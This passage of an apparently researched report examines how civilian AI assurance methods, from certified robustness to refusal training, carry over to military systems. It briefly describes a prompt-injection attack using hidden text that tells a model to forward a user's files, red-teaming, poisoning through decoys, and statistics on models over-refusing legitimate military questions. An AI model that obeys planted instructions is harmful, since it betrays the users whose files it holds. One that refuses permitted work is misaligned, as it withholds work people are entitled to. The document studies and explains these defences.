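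If the inputs may vary by 0.15, the ranges become 0.35 to 1.25 and 0 to 0.5. Because they overlap, the method cannot certify the answer. The answer is still safe, because no single pair of inputs produces both the lowest "clear" and the highest "obstacle". An exact method would show that "clear" always exceeds "obstacle" by at least 0.15. Exact methods usually express the whole network as logical or numerical constraints and use a solver to search for a counterexample, which takes far more computing. According to Cohen and colleagues, in 2019 exact methods could handle networks with at most about 100,000 intermediate values, and only if engineers had trained the networks in a way that limited what they could learn.

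The same solver can check civilian and military systems, but the requirement it checks depends on what the system is for. Engineers of a delivery drone might try to prove that its collision-avoidance network never turns the drone towards an aircraft less than 500 metres away. Engineers of an interceptor drone, which destroys other drones by ramming them, would want to prove nearly the opposite.

Some military requirements cannot be written precisely enough for a solver. The laws of war forbid attacks on civilians, but nobody has a formula that distinguishes civilians from fighters by pixel values. A verifier also needs a mathematical description of the inputs it should cover, such as "every pixel up to 2% brighter" rather than "partly hidden under branches". Formal verification is therefore most useful to weapon designers for properties that also matter in civilian machines, such as staying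 within a permitted area or leaving enough fuel to return.

### Uncertainty estimation

A classifier normally gives each label a score between 0 and 1, but the score is often a poor guide to how likely the label is to be correct. To calibrate the scores, engineers collect the images that scored about 0.8, count how many the classifier labelled correctly, and adjust the scores if the proportion is far from 80%. They can also train several networks separately and treat disagreement between them as a sign that the label may be wrong.

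Conformal prediction uses the classifier's scores to guarantee a maximum error rate. The engineers set aside some labelled images and record the score the classifier gives each image's correct label. If 95% of these scores are above 0.3, the system reports every label that scores at least 0.3 on a new image. With a small correction for the number of images set aside, the reported labels will include the right one at least 95% of the time. An image that scores 0.5 for "tractor" and 0.4 for "missile launcher" gets both labels, and a person can check it. The guarantee holds only if the new images come from the same source as the ones set aside.

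These calculations apply to any subject, and engineers want them for all kinds of critical systems. Thales' *Maîtriser l’IA de confiance*, a white paper on AI in fields from aviation to defence, calls for confidence scores to handle uncertainty in the data, the model and the statistical assumptions. The right threshold for acting on a score depends on the system's purpose. If failing to notice a vehicle on a runway is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, a warning system should sound whenever the probability of a vehicle is above 1%. A weapon should hold fire when the probability that its target is a launcher is below 99%, if striking a tractor is 99 times as bad as missing a launcher. A military user who copied the civilian threshold along with the method would get dangerous results.

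The time available for a second opinion also matters. A factory can set a doubtful weld aside for an inspector, but there is no time for review when a missile is a few seconds from impact. The missile's designers therefore have to decide in advance what it should do when the scores are ambiguous.

### Runtime monitoring

Some failures appear only once a system is in use. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), a white paper by experts from industry, universities and defence ministries, describes runtime assurance as a set of techniques for watching a system while it operates and correcting it when it deviates. A monitor compares inputs with the conditions engineers designed the system for and checks that certain statements stay true, such as "the aircraft is above its minimum altitude". If a check fails, the system carries out a planned response, such as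 alerting an operator, switching to a simpler backup or shutting down some functions.

The European Defence Agency expects developers to depend more on runtime assurance as AI spreads, because they find it increasingly difficult to test everything in advance. The monitoring changes little between civilian and military uses. The same program can detect an unusually dark camera image or a disagreement between two sensors on either a bus or a bomber. A monitor on a weapon should also track whether an operator has authorised an attack, because one of the hazards the agency lists is an AI system that exceeds its authority and starts an unintended engagement.

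The planned response depends much more on purpose. When a monitor detects a problem, a delivery drone can land and a train can stop. An armed drone that lands may hand its explosives and software to the enemy, and one that returns to base may lead the enemy there. Its designers might prefer it to abandon the attack and destroy itself over empty ground, which no civilian regulator would accept from a delivery drone. A monitor that relies on human help is also useless if jamming cuts the radio link. Thales' *Building Trustworthy AI for Critical Systems* mentions jammed connections among the constraints on such systems, along with tight limits on size, weight and power.

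Groups of machines need to be monitored as a whole, because a drone swarm can drift out of its permitted area even if each drone keeps a safe distance from its neighbours. The European Defence Agency lists this kind of monitoring as an open research topic and gives drone swarms and autonomous vehicles in traffic as examples, so a civilian solution would probably be useful for both.

### The W-shaped lifecycle and the operational design domain

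Engineers of aircraft and other critical systems have long organised their work in the shape of a V. They go down the left side from requirements to detailed design, and up the right side from tests of single parts to tests of the whole system. At each level on the right, they check the result against the requirements at the same level on the left.

Machine learning does not fit this scheme well, because much of a model's behaviour comes from data and not from a written design. The W-shaped lifecycle therefore uses two Vs. The first takes place on development computers:

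- Engineers turn the system requirements into requirements for the AI component, meaning the model and the processing immediately before and after it. They also describe the component's operational design domain.
- They collect and prepare data that represent those conditions.
- They choose a type of model, train candidates and compare them.
- They verify the best candidate for robustness, stability and performance on new data.

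In the second V, engineers put the verified model on the hardware that will run it, such as a processor in an aircraft. They may have to shrink the model by removing connections or storing its numbers with fewer digits, which can change its answers. They repeat the earlier tests and measure the model's memory use, energy consumption and longest possible response time. Finally, they test the complete system.

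Thales recommends using both the requirements and the data to describe the operational design domain, which connects the two. Engineers start with the conditions in which the customer will use the system, then check which of those conditions the available data cover. If a railway camera has to work in snow and the dataset has no winter images, the engineers must either collect some or remove snow from the domain.

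The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and standards groups developed the W-shaped lifecycle for civil aviation. Thales presents it as suitable for any critical system, and its examples include pilot assistance in fighter aircraft, dialysis equipment and cybersecurity. Before the lifecycle starts, Thales also adds a decision about which functions AI should perform at all. Airliners' flight controls contain no AI, and EASA does not currently plan to allow it in the most critical functions. A military authority would have to decide for itself which functions to exclude.

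The steps remain the same for a weapon, but much of their content changes. According to the European Defence Agency, rules in civil aviation fix flight paths and procedures, and changes are rare and announced long in advance, so engineers can treat the domain as fixed. In war, an opponent deliberately changes the conditions, using concealment and deception to make the system fail. Military data are also scarcer. Armed forces may have only a few examples of an enemy vehicle, often secret, and a move to new terrain can make them obsolete. The agency recommends using synthetic data and adapting models from other fields, such as civil protection.

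Armed forces also count different things as failures. Safety engineering deals mostly with accidents, as the agency's paper explains. Mission-critical functions are those an armed force needs to achieve its aim, and the threats to them are often deliberate. An aircraft that fails to detect a missile battery may have no safety fault in this sense, even though its crew could die. A civilian lifecycle doesn't include a requirement to detect missile batteries unless a military user adds it.

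Thales describes a smaller version of the same problem in civilian systems. A delivery drone may encounter a building site that was not there the day before, and air traffic software has to cope with unexpected weather. But nobody makes these changes to exploit the software's weaknesses, and an operator can usually ground a delivery drone until engineers have updated it.

### Missile batteries camouflaged overnight

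The European Defence Agency illustrates the difference with a fighter aircraft whose AI detects anti-aircraft missile batteries. Overnight, the enemy covers the batteries with vegetation. The model has learned to treat vegetation as background, so it misses batteries it would have detected the day before. The agency's solution is to retrain the model before the next mission so that it recognises camouflaged batteries.

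Certified robustness would not have helped, because its guarantee covers only much smaller changes than this one. Suppose the branches change 2,000 pixels of a greyscale image by 100 brightness levels out of 255. The distance between the old image and the new one is √2,000 × 100/255, or about 17.5, which is 27 times the radius of 0.64 in the earlier example. Even if the classifier gave the same label to all of 100,000 noisy copies, the certified radius with the same noise and 99.9% confidence would be only about 1.9.

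The camouflage also falls outside the tested domain, unless the engineers included it in their data. The conformal guarantee no longer holds, because the new images come from a different source than the ones set aside. A runtime monitor might not raise an alarm either, because it checks for unusual inputs and good camouflage makes a missile battery look like ordinary woodland.

Retraining solves the detection problem but creates a need for new evidence that the system is reliable. If a system's true failure rate is *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate compatible with such a result at 95% confidence, which is about 3/*n*. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the engineers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%.

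This result applies to the model they tested, under the conditions of the test. Retraining changes some or all of the model's parameters, so the old result is no longer evidence about the new model. The engineers can run the 3,000 old images through the new model within minutes to check whether it still recognises uncamouflaged batteries. For camouflaged ones, they have only the images from the last few hours. With 30 of these and no failures, the bound on the failure rate is about 10%. Even that is optimistic, because 30 pictures of the same battery from one reconnaissance flight are not independent tests.

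An enemy that knows the other side retrains its models every night on images from the front may also put up decoys to influence what the models learn. This is a physical version of the poisoning attack that Shipp and colleagues describe. Airport operators have much less reason to fear that someone will alter a runway to corrupt their models' training data.

Thales gives a similar example, with tanks instead of missile batteries, and adds that craters, debris and dust from shelling constantly change how a battlefield looks. The company considers it unrealistic to repeat the entire W for every update, because this would take too long and cost too much. It wants industry to develop faster methods with the certifying authorities. Those authorities would have to decide how much safety to trade for the mission and report the remaining risk to military commanders. Two Thales researchers, Fateh Kaakai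 and Michel Barreteau, co-wrote both white papers, so the papers' agreement is not independent confirmation.

The European Defence Agency's paper is also inconsistent about how urgent deception is. It later calls tricks such as painting tanks pink a "very remote concern" while autonomous vehicles still struggle to cross natural terrain without satellite navigation. Both views can be right for different systems, since camouflage is a bigger problem for an aircraft that already detects missile batteries than for a vehicle that cannot yet navigate. Still, if the camouflage problem is as serious as the example suggests, the civilian W is suitable for the first version of a military system but inadequate for its nightly updates. A civilian project that found a quick, reliable way to requalify delivery drones after each update would fill this gap.

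### Generative AI

LLMs need different methods, because their outputs are open-ended and their range of uses is too wide for a precise operational design domain. In 2025 the European Defence Agency recommended that defence organisations develop a standard way of evaluating general-purpose models for mission planning, threat analysis and decision support. The agency's criteria include accuracy, robustness, transparency and compliance with the law, most of which a hospital could also use. The agency also suggests borrowing from the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems.

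**Hallucination detection.** A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. One way to detect it is to ask the model the same question several times and group the answers by meaning. The model is more likely to be right if ten answers agree than if they contradict each other. Engineers can measure the disagreement as entropy, −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the share of answers in each group. Ten matching answers give 0, and a split of five, three and two gives about 1.0. Another program can also check each statement against the documents the model was supposed to use.

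Both checks work the same way whether the question concerns a patient's allergies or the location of an enemy brigade, though a military user has to supply the documents and keep them secure. Both fail when the sources are false. If the enemy has planted a fake order, a model that summarises it faithfully will give ten consistent answers with a correct reference. Hospital records contain errors too, but seldom forgeries meant to mislead.

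An attacker can manipulate an LLM by hiding an instruction in a web page or document it will read, such as white text telling it to ignore its task and forward the user's files. Developers train models to treat text from these sources as information, not as commands. They also limit what a model can do without approval, so a successful attack does less damage. An intelligence service that feeds captured documents to an LLM needs the same protections, but it would have to assume more capable attackers than a bank does and mark more of its sources as untrusted.

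Red-teamers look for failures by attacking a system the way an opponent would. They write deceptive prompts by hand or have another model generate thousands of them, then record which ones succeed. These techniques carry over directly to weapons, but the scoring has to change. If a public chatbot gives a detailed answer about the weak points of an air defence system, testers count it as a failure. When they test a military planning tool, they may count that answer as a failure only if it reaches someone without clearance, and they may also count it as a failure if the tool doesn't answer.

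**Instruction-following.** Developers train models to follow instructions using examples of good responses and ratings that people or other models give to competing answers. They can automatically check whether a model has followed some instructions, such as a request for a reply of under 100 words that mentions a certain place. Military staff write orders and reports in fixed formats, so they benefit from this training at least as much as office workers. Developers may need to add examples in military language, but the method stays the same.

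**Refusal training.** Developers use similar techniques to teach models to decline some requests. They pair examples of requests the model should decline with polite refusals, and add harmless requests that sound similar so that the model does not refuse too much. Someone has to sort requests into these two groups, and the sorting depends on their view of who the users are and what those users may do. A question about how to ambush a convoy usually belongs with the refusals for a public chatbot, but it is an ordinary question at an army's training school.

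Models made for the public are poorly suited to military work. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 public models on questions that US Army veterans had chosen as realistic but likely to trigger a refusal. The models refused between about 26% and 98% of the questions.

Some developers have adjusted their models in response. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* describes versions of Claude that "refuse less when engaging with classified information" and states that they went through the same safety tests as its other models. This is a limited change, since people who work with secret documents need a model that will read them. It also shows that a developer can change what a model refuses for one group of users and still test it for safety.

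The Pentagon's request to OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates" was much broader, but it is disputed whether OpenAI accepted it. OpenAI told Biddle that it rejected the wording and that the signed agreement does not contain it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document containing the phrase was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later.

OpenAI says in *Our agreement with the Department of War* that it keeps "full discretion over our safety stack" and that nobody may use its technology to direct autonomous weapons. It adds that other AI laboratories have reduced or removed their safeguards for national security customers and rely mainly on usage policies. OpenAI has an interest in this comparison with its competitors. The distinction between safeguards and usage policies is still useful, because refusal training also affects people who ignore a usage policy.

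*The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the department has opened special versions of ChatGPT and Grok to its staff. Such versions may differ from the public ones only in security and hosting, so calling them special does not mean that they refuse fewer requests.

An army may also want a model to refuse more requests in some areas. It could train the model to withhold secrets from users without clearance, or to reject an order to plan an attack on a hospital. The training technique carries over to these cases, and only the list of forbidden requests changes.

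### How far each method depends on purpose

The table lists the methods from least to most dependent on intended use. The ranking is a judgement based on how much a military user would have to replace.

| Method | What stays the same | What a military user has to change | Dependence on purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified robustness | Theorem and sampling procedure | Training images, noise level | Very low |
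| Hallucination detection | Comparison of repeated answers, checks against sources | Reference documents | Very low |
| Instruction-following | Training procedure and automatic checks | Example tasks | Low |
| Adversarial testing and training | Search for harmful changes | Images, assumptions about the attacker | Low |
| Resistance to manipulated inputs | Separation of information from commands, limited permissions | List of untrusted sources | Low |
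| Formal verification | Solver | Assumptions and requirements | Low for the solver, high for the requirements |
| Red-teaming | Attack techniques | Definition of a failure | Low for the attacks, high for the scoring |
| Uncertainty estimation | Calibration and conformal prediction | Calibration data, thresholds for action | Moderate |
| Runtime monitoring | Detection of unusual conditions | Authorisation checks, response to a fault | Moderate |
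| W-shaped lifecycle and operational design domain | Sequence of steps | Operating conditions, mission requirements, approval of rapid updates | Moderate for the first version, high for updates |
| Refusal training | Training technique | Which requests the model should refuse, and from whom | High |

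## Evidence that civilian methods reach military AI

An attack library or a proof tool can work on a weapon's camera with little change, but that does not show that anyone has used it there. Public evidence of transfer comes in four strengths:

- Available: armed forces and their suppliers can get the method and are free to use it.
- Recommended: a military body has suggested it to developers or testers.
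- Adopted: a team that builds or tests military systems uses it at work.
- Fielded: it is part of a system that armed forces operate, or it helped that system pass its tests.

Passing tests has to count as evidence that a civilian method reached military AI, because testing software stays in the laboratory. Engineers could spend months checking a targeting camera with a civilian tool, and the finished product would contain none of the tool's code or any other trace that outsiders could see. A company can also skip a level, for instance by adopting a tool that nobody recommended.

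### Open-source tools on a European defence list

The European Defence Agency published an annex of tools and procedures alongside its 2025 white paper. It lists four open-source tools for checking the security and robustness of models:

- the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), IBM's library for attacking and defending models
- CleverHans, which generates attacks
- TensorFlow Privacy, which helps developers train models without exposing sensitive data
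- RobustDG, from Microsoft Research, which helps a model cope with data from a new source

None of the four tools comes from an arms manufacturer. The annex also lists commercial products from HiddenLayer, Protopia and Bosch, and calls both lists non-exhaustive. It names no armed force that uses any of them. The white paper describes its approach as "food for thought", so its recommendation of the four tools is weak.

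The annex also sets out a ten-step process for developing military AI, from the first idea to monitoring in service. It cites a 2020 academic workshop paper by Alexander Lavin and Gregory Renard on readiness levels for machine learning. The military version adds the customer's officers and technical staff to the early reviews. Parts of the text are still better suited to an internet company than to an army. One step suggests counting false positives among the top results of a recommender system, and another mentions "business KPIs" (key performance indicators).

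Any change to a deployed model sends it back to the integration step or earlier. This rule looks especially hard to keep in war, because it would leave little time for the overnight retraining that the agency's own white paper calls for.

Two products in the annex are closer to adoption. Ansys offers a method and a set of design and simulation programs that it also aims at carmakers and the aerospace industry. IABG, a German consultancy that works on defence projects, is developing a kit that tests object detectors for robustness, uncertainty and other properties. The kit needs only test images, information about the test scenarios and the ability to run the model, so a manufacturer can keep the model's internal workings secret. The annex names no military customer for either product.

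### GARD and traffic in both directions

ART began at a civilian company and later appeared on a European defence list. In between, the US military's research agency, DARPA, paid for part of its development through a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD).

IBM started ART in 2018 and gave it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after open-source software, in 2020, according to VentureBeat. DARPA (2021) confirms that ART began outside GARD, as a way for academics to share tools. GARD then paid to add datasets, evaluation methods and complete testing processes. IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* lists four threats that ART covers: altered inputs, poisoned training data, theft of a model through repeated queries, and attacks that reveal private training data.

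DARPA's *GARD* credits researchers from IBM, Google Research, the University of Chicago, the non-profit MITRE and the contractor Two Six Technologies with a set of public resources. One is Armory, a platform for testing defences against known attacks under repeatable conditions. It takes most of its attacks from ART and its scenarios from MITRE. Another is APRICOT, a dataset for studying printed patches that fool object detectors in the real world. Google Research contributed a collection of defences known to be broken, so that researchers can practise finding the faults. Intel led a separate GARD team with the Georgia Institute of Technology.

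DARPA deliberately published these resources. Bruce Draper, who managed the programme, compared the field to cryptography, where methods improve because anyone may try to break them. Publication also meant that a carmaker could use tools the US military had paid for.

DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that Matt Turek, a deputy office director at DARPA, said in March 2024 that the agency had given some of the tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which could customise them for military needs. The article also reports that the Pentagon had requested $10 million for GARD in the 2024 budget year and nothing for 2025, because the programme was ending.

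IBM's researchers also built HEART, a military extension of ART whose documentation describes it as "tailored for real-world DoD use cases". It contains a selection of ART's methods and works with the other programs in JATIC, the CDAO's joint test suite. Like ART, HEART is open-source, so civilian developers can use it.

HEART's *DoD Tutorial* follows a fictional Pentagon test engineer called Amelia, who has to check an object detector for drones that may do surveillance and "potentially even autonomous target identification". The example itself uses five harmless street scenes from a public dataset, and the detector's labels include everyday objects such as teddy bears and toothbrushes. The detector gets a perfect score before the attacks begin, but only because the code compares its output with its own most confident detections. The tutorial is good evidence that IBM intended HEART for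 military drones, but it doesn't show that anyone has used it to test a real one.

The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, points readers to ART, Armory and APRICOT. The Pentagon has also adopted ART's methods in its testing tools, as part of JATIC. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) aims to help testers with no AI expertise reach "an ~80-90% solution" using ready-made guides and code.

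There is much less evidence that these methods have reached the field. DARPA says the ability to assess deployed military AI for such weaknesses is still limited, and it calls the battlefield risks "largely unknown". Nathaniel Bastian, who runs DARPA's follow-up programme SABER, says in a DARPA announcement that no well-developed capability exists for the task. SABER is meant to create a team that attacks military AI under realistic conditions. BAE Systems won a $3.9 million contract for this work, according to *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026).

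A fielded system may still contain a defence developed under GARD. A manufacturer can train a model to resist attacks even if the army has no good way of testing the result in combat conditions. But it is too early to conclude from the 2024 handover that GARD has made weapons in service robust.

### Aviation standards and the people who adapt them

The European Defence Agency credits its W-shaped lifecycle to two civil aviation documents: a concept paper by EASA and ED-324/ARP6983, a guideline that the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE were still finishing when the white paper came out. The agency suggests two older civil aviation guidelines for writing the software and designing the chips. For the system as a whole, it also mentions NATO and national military standards.

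This is a firmer recommendation than the list of tools, because the agency organises its whole account of how to engineer military AI around the lifecycle, but it does not amount to adoption. The agency proposes that an expert group choose the best standards for defence and look for gaps, and it has already named several gaps. The first issue of ED-324 covers only models that learn from labelled examples before release and do not learn afterwards. The agency also wants standards for systems that learn by trial and error, for hybrid AI, for training with little data and for rapid requalification.

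The guideline is only partly a civil source. Thales works on it in EUROCAE's working group WG-114 with EASA, the US Federal Aviation Administration, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, a subsidiary of the missile manufacturer RTX. Thales also helps to write standards for French military AI in a group overseen by the defence procurement agency (DGA) and the defence ministry's AI agency (AMIAD). A company with staff in both groups can carry an idea from one to the other without a joint research project.

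The white paper's authorship supports the same conclusion. Seven of its 16 authors work for Thales, Airbus, the missile manufacturer MBDA or the Spanish defence company Indra. Ten of the wider working group's 42 members were from Thales, Airbus and Safran, which all helped to found Confiance.ai. Naval Group, another founder, had no members in the working group.

The lists give names and employers but not past projects, so they show an overlap between companies but not whether any of these engineers also worked in Confiance.ai. The timing would have allowed it, since the working group grew out of a workshop in September 2023, when Confiance.ai was still running and had not yet opened its methods to outsiders. However, the authors cite the aviation documents for the lifecycle.

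### Reuse inside Thales

The most direct link between Confiance.ai and military work is BattleBox, a Thales product that collects attacks on AI models and defences against them. Thales (2026) states in a catalogue of its AI products that BattleBox protected the intellectual property of model creators in Confiance.ai and made it possible to train models on sensitive data in defence programmes.

The protection works by watermarking. Developers train the model to give unexpected answers to a small, secret set of inputs. If a competitor's model gives the same answers, it is probably a copy. With sensitive training data, the problem is different: developers have to keep secrets from leaking through the finished model. The company therefore used the same tools for different purposes in its civilian and military work.

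Thales says BattleBox was adopted in defence programmes. This does not show that Confiance.ai contributed to those programmes, because BattleBox belongs to Thales and the catalogue does not give the order of events. The consortium may have given Thales's engineers practice and criticism that improved the tool, or it may have been just another customer. The catalogue also lists BattleBox as available for "All Thales products using AI", which would include sensors on combat aircraft, but this does not show that BattleBox is used in them.

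The team behind BattleBox has also worked directly for the military. In 2023 it won a DGA challenge to identify which images had been used to train a model and to recover information that was supposed to have been removed from it. An attacker could use the same skill to learn which images an enemy's target recogniser was trained on.

Thales dates its approach to trustworthy AI to 2019, before Confiance.ai, and describes that programme as a step in the same direction. It says the AI in the Talios targeting pod, which finds targets for the crew of the Rafale fighter, came from its own laboratory. Thomas Delavallade, an AI specialist at the company, says its designers make the system's decisions traceable even though the law doesn't require this for defence products. This suggests that Thales would have worked on reliable target detection even without Confiance.ai.

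Methods also move from Thales's military business to civilian customers. DigitalCrew is a set of programs that detect, classify and track threats in camera images. According to the catalogue, the British army uses parts of it on the Ajax armoured vehicle, and conservationists in Africa use it on aircraft to look for poachers.

### cortAIx

In early 2026 Naval Group bought 20% of cortAIx France, the French arm of Thales's AI accelerator, and joined its governance. Thales lists the planned applications as collaborative combat, decision support, electronic warfare, training and logistics. In collaborative combat, one operator manages several systems at once.

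About 15 Naval Group employees joined the cortAIx teams between March and July 2026, according to the venture's chief executive, Mickael Brossard, in Naval Group's *cortAIx*. They know the ships and what their crews need, while Thales's data scientists lead the engineering with "proven methods and tools". The teams are studying autonomy for drone swarms, among other uses, and were about to start on close-range combat. A project takes three to nine months, partly because the teams can reuse "technological bricks" Thales has already developed. AMIAD and the French AI company Mistral are among the outside partners, and the aircraft manufacturer Dassault Aviation made a separate agreement with cortAIx in late 2025.

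Thales and Naval Group, the venture's owners, both helped found Confiance.ai and are partners in its successor, CSIA. If their engineers learned something useful in those projects, cortAIx is an obvious place to apply it, but Brossard does not say which components the teams reuse or where they came from. The venture is therefore strong evidence that naval AI adopts Thales's methods, but only circumstantial evidence that it adopts Confiance.ai's. The two companies also did not need a research consortium to bring them together, since Thales was already a major shareholder in Naval Group.

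### Commercial models in a fielded system

The clearest case of civilian AI in a fielded military system involves no joint research. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) gives Pentagon staff access to commercial generative models inside several military platforms, including the Maven Smart System, which combines data for intelligence and targeting. Stanley (2026) told the House Armed Services Committee that Maven and a related data platform had enabled US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets within weeks during Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran.

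If developers trained a language model to follow instructions or resist manipulation for office customers, the military version keeps that training unless someone retrains it. In this sense, civilian safety research methods have reached military systems. But neither source shows that a language model helped choose any of the 13,000 targets, because much of what Maven does needs no generative AI. The models also reached Maven through procurement, so an army may have little need for a research partnership to get civilian methods.

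### Patents and research documents

These examples may not be typical, so a systematic count would help. In *Dual-Use and Trustworthy?*, Schmid, Riebe and Reuter (2022) looked for such a count in patents, which cite the earlier patents an invention builds on. They reasoned that if civilian AI was moving into weapons, weapons patents should cite AI patents.

One study examined 5,365 patents from EU countries, published between January 2008 and June 2018. Patents in the class G06N, which covers neural networks and similar techniques, counted as civilian AI. Patents in F41 and F42, which cover weapons and ammunition, counted as military. Only 724 of the patents cited others, making 2,438 citations in total. Of these, 1,890 came from weapons patents and 524 from AI patents, and the origin of 24 was unknown.

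No citation linked the two fields. If the 1,890 weapons citations were independent, this would imply with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.16% of such citations go to AI patents.

Because a weapons company can also hold civilian patents, the researchers then classified the companies behind the German patents as civilian or military, mainly by their arms sales. They again found almost no exchange, with only three pairs in which a civilian company cited a defence company's AI patent and one pair between two defence companies, Airbus and Lockheed Martin. Rheinmetall cited its own patents 231 times. Schmid and colleagues concluded that AI moved between the civilian and military fields only inside individual organisations.

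The patent data are evidence against the idea that civilian AI flows easily into weapons, but weak evidence about safety methods. The weapons classes cover guns, missiles and ammunition, so a patent on software that finds targets in radar data could fall outside them. Schmid and colleagues acknowledge that companies may keep inventions secret or rent machine learning as a service. An engineer who downloads ART has no reason to cite it in a patent. The data also end three years before Confiance.ai began and well before language models came into wide use, so they cannot measure the effects of either.

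For the second part of the study, the researchers read 13 documents from Fraunhofer IOSB, a German institute that does both civilian and military research. The military projects put more emphasis on robustness and accuracy, and the civilian projects put more on explainability. To the researchers' surprise, civilian work, such as a project on self-driving cars, also put more emphasis on awareness of the surroundings. The sample is small and, as the researchers point out, not representative, but it suggests that military developers most want robustness research, on which the French consortium spent much of its effort.

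### Confiance.ai and fielded weapons

No known public source documents a Confiance.ai component in a fielded weapon. Thales's catalogue describes 20 defence uses of AI, from radars to mine hunting, and links Confiance.ai to BattleBox but not to any of these products. This lack of documentation is weak evidence that no fielded weapon contains such a component, since manufacturers rarely publish which tools they used to test equipment such as targeting pods.

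The table gives the highest level that public evidence supports for each finding. The last column is a judgement about whether the transfer needed a civilian research consortium that included defence contractors.

| Method or tool | Highest level shown | Did it need a consortium? |
|---|---|---|
| CleverHans, TensorFlow Privacy, RobustDG | Recommended, weakly | No, publication was enough |
| ART and HEART | Adopted in the Pentagon's test suite | No, IBM published ART and the military paid to extend it |
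| W-shaped lifecycle | Recommended | No, though contractors helped to write the aviation guideline |
| BattleBox | Adopted in Thales's defence programmes | Probably not, as Thales owns it |
| Thales's methods in cortAIx | Adopted in naval projects | Probably not |
| Commercial generative models | Fielded in Maven | No, the Pentagon bought access |
| Confiance.ai's own tools | Available | Not since they became public in 2024 |

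A consortium can still cause transfer to military use that publication alone would not. If Thales used a Confiance.ai method on a military system in 2022, before the public release, the programme gave it a head start. If Thales first did so in 2025, any competitor could have done the same, and the programme contributed only by producing the method. Company-specific versions that never enter the public catalogue would also be evidence of such transfer, and CSIA plans to make some.

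It is harder to trace whether engineers carry skills from civilian projects to military ones. Thales verified a detector of "objects of interest" in aerial images for Confiance.ai, and it also sells a pod that detects targets from the air. An engineer who worked on the Confiance.ai detector would know which tests had failed and which trust scores had been misleading, details that papers often omit. Staff records or dated test reports could show whether anyone moved from one project to the other, but Thales has not published them.

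## The EU's separation of civil and defence research funding

Governments can try to keep civilian research out of weapons by paying for civil and military work from separate budgets. The European Union has done this for about 40 years. Its rule applies to EU-funded projects on trustworthy AI, which defence contractors may join, but it did not apply to Confiance.ai, because the French state was that programme's main public funder. The EU began to relax the rule in late 2025.

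### Horizon Europe and the European Defence Fund

Under the EU budget for 2021 to 2027, most research money goes through Horizon Europe, which started with about €95.5 billion for subjects including cancer and computing. The European Defence Fund (EDF) started with just under €8 billion, about a third of it for research and the rest for development, such as building and testing prototypes.

Article 7 of the Horizon Europe regulation, adopted in 2021, requires research under the programme to have "an exclusive focus on civil applications". It also bans transfers between the civil and defence research budgets and requires the EU to avoid unnecessary duplication between the two. Research under the European Defence Fund (EDF) must focus exclusively on defence. Both kinds of research formally belong to one framework programme, but the EDF has its own regulation, calls for proposals and participation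 rules. An EDF project normally needs at least three organisations from three different countries.

The EDF regulation also bars the fund from supporting lethal autonomous weapons that leave people without meaningful control over the choice and engagement of human targets, although the fund may support defences against such weapons. Horizon Europe has no equivalent rule because weapons projects should already be ineligible. The limit on autonomy therefore applies to a targeting system built with EDF money, but not to one that a company builds with its own money using methods from a civil project.

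### How the Commission judges a project

The European Commission, which runs both programmes, says in its guidance for applicants that a project's aims determine whether it passes the civil-focus test. The Commission will not fund research intended for military purposes. It does accept military partners and research that leads to generic technologies or dual-use goods, provided that civil applications motivate the work. Under the previous programme, Horizon 2020, applicants with a military partner had to explain how that partner's role related to a civil application, such as police work.

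A test based on possible later uses would be hard to apply. Better batteries, cameras and computer chips all have military uses, as do most robustness methods, so the Commission would have to reject a large part of the funding applications it receives.

Independent experts assess each application on paper. They can see the partners' chosen use cases, the data they will use and the customers they name, but not what a company intends to do with the results five years later.

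A project with a purely civil aim can qualify for Horizon Europe funding even if an army could use all its results. News reports often describe the rule as stricter than this. In September 2025, the research news service Science|Business wrote that Horizon Europe had excluded projects with both civilian and defence applications, which is right only for projects that aim at both.

### Contractors, general-purpose tools and Israeli start-ups

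If Thales joined a Horizon Europe project to verify a runway camera, the project would be eligible for funding because its aim is civil. The company's missile business would not affect eligibility. The project would be ineligible if the application also promised to adapt the method for a fighter's targeting pod.

The exclusive civil focus rule covers only the activities that the grant pays for. If Thales left the targeting pod out of its application and later adapted the method for it at its own expense, it would not breach the rule. Companies with military plans therefore have a reason not to mention them, which makes any later transfer harder to trace.

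A general-purpose robustness tool is harder to judge because its aim isn't evident from the tool itself, so the experts have to infer it from the test cases. The project passes if the partners test on street scenes and probably fails if they test on aerial images of rocket launchers. This restriction barely limits a contractor, which can run the finished tool on its own military images in an afternoon.

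Confiance.ai might not have qualified for the EU's civil research funding in the form it took. Its partners listed defence among their first sectors, which is hard to reconcile with an exclusive focus on civil applications. They could probably have solved the problem by removing defence from the list, without changing any of the methods.

In July 2025, during the war in Gaza, the European Commission proposed suspending Israeli companies' access to the European Innovation Council's Accelerator. The Accelerator is part of Horizon Europe and supports start-ups by giving them grants and buying shares in them. The Commission argued that Israel had breached the human rights clause of its association agreement with the EU. It said the companies were working on technologies with potential dual-use applications, and named cybersecurity, drones and AI. Israeli universities would have kept their access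 to joint research projects. The proposal needed a qualified majority of EU governments and did not get one when their ambassadors discussed it that month.

The Commission did not accuse the start-ups of breaking the civil-focus rule. A company that develops drones for inspecting power lines has a civil aim, even if its country's army is an obvious customer. To stop EU money from supporting technology that the Israeli army might use, the Commission needed a different legal basis that depended on where a company was established. The case is good evidence that the civil-focus rule never barred later military use.

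### Dual-use funding in the current programme

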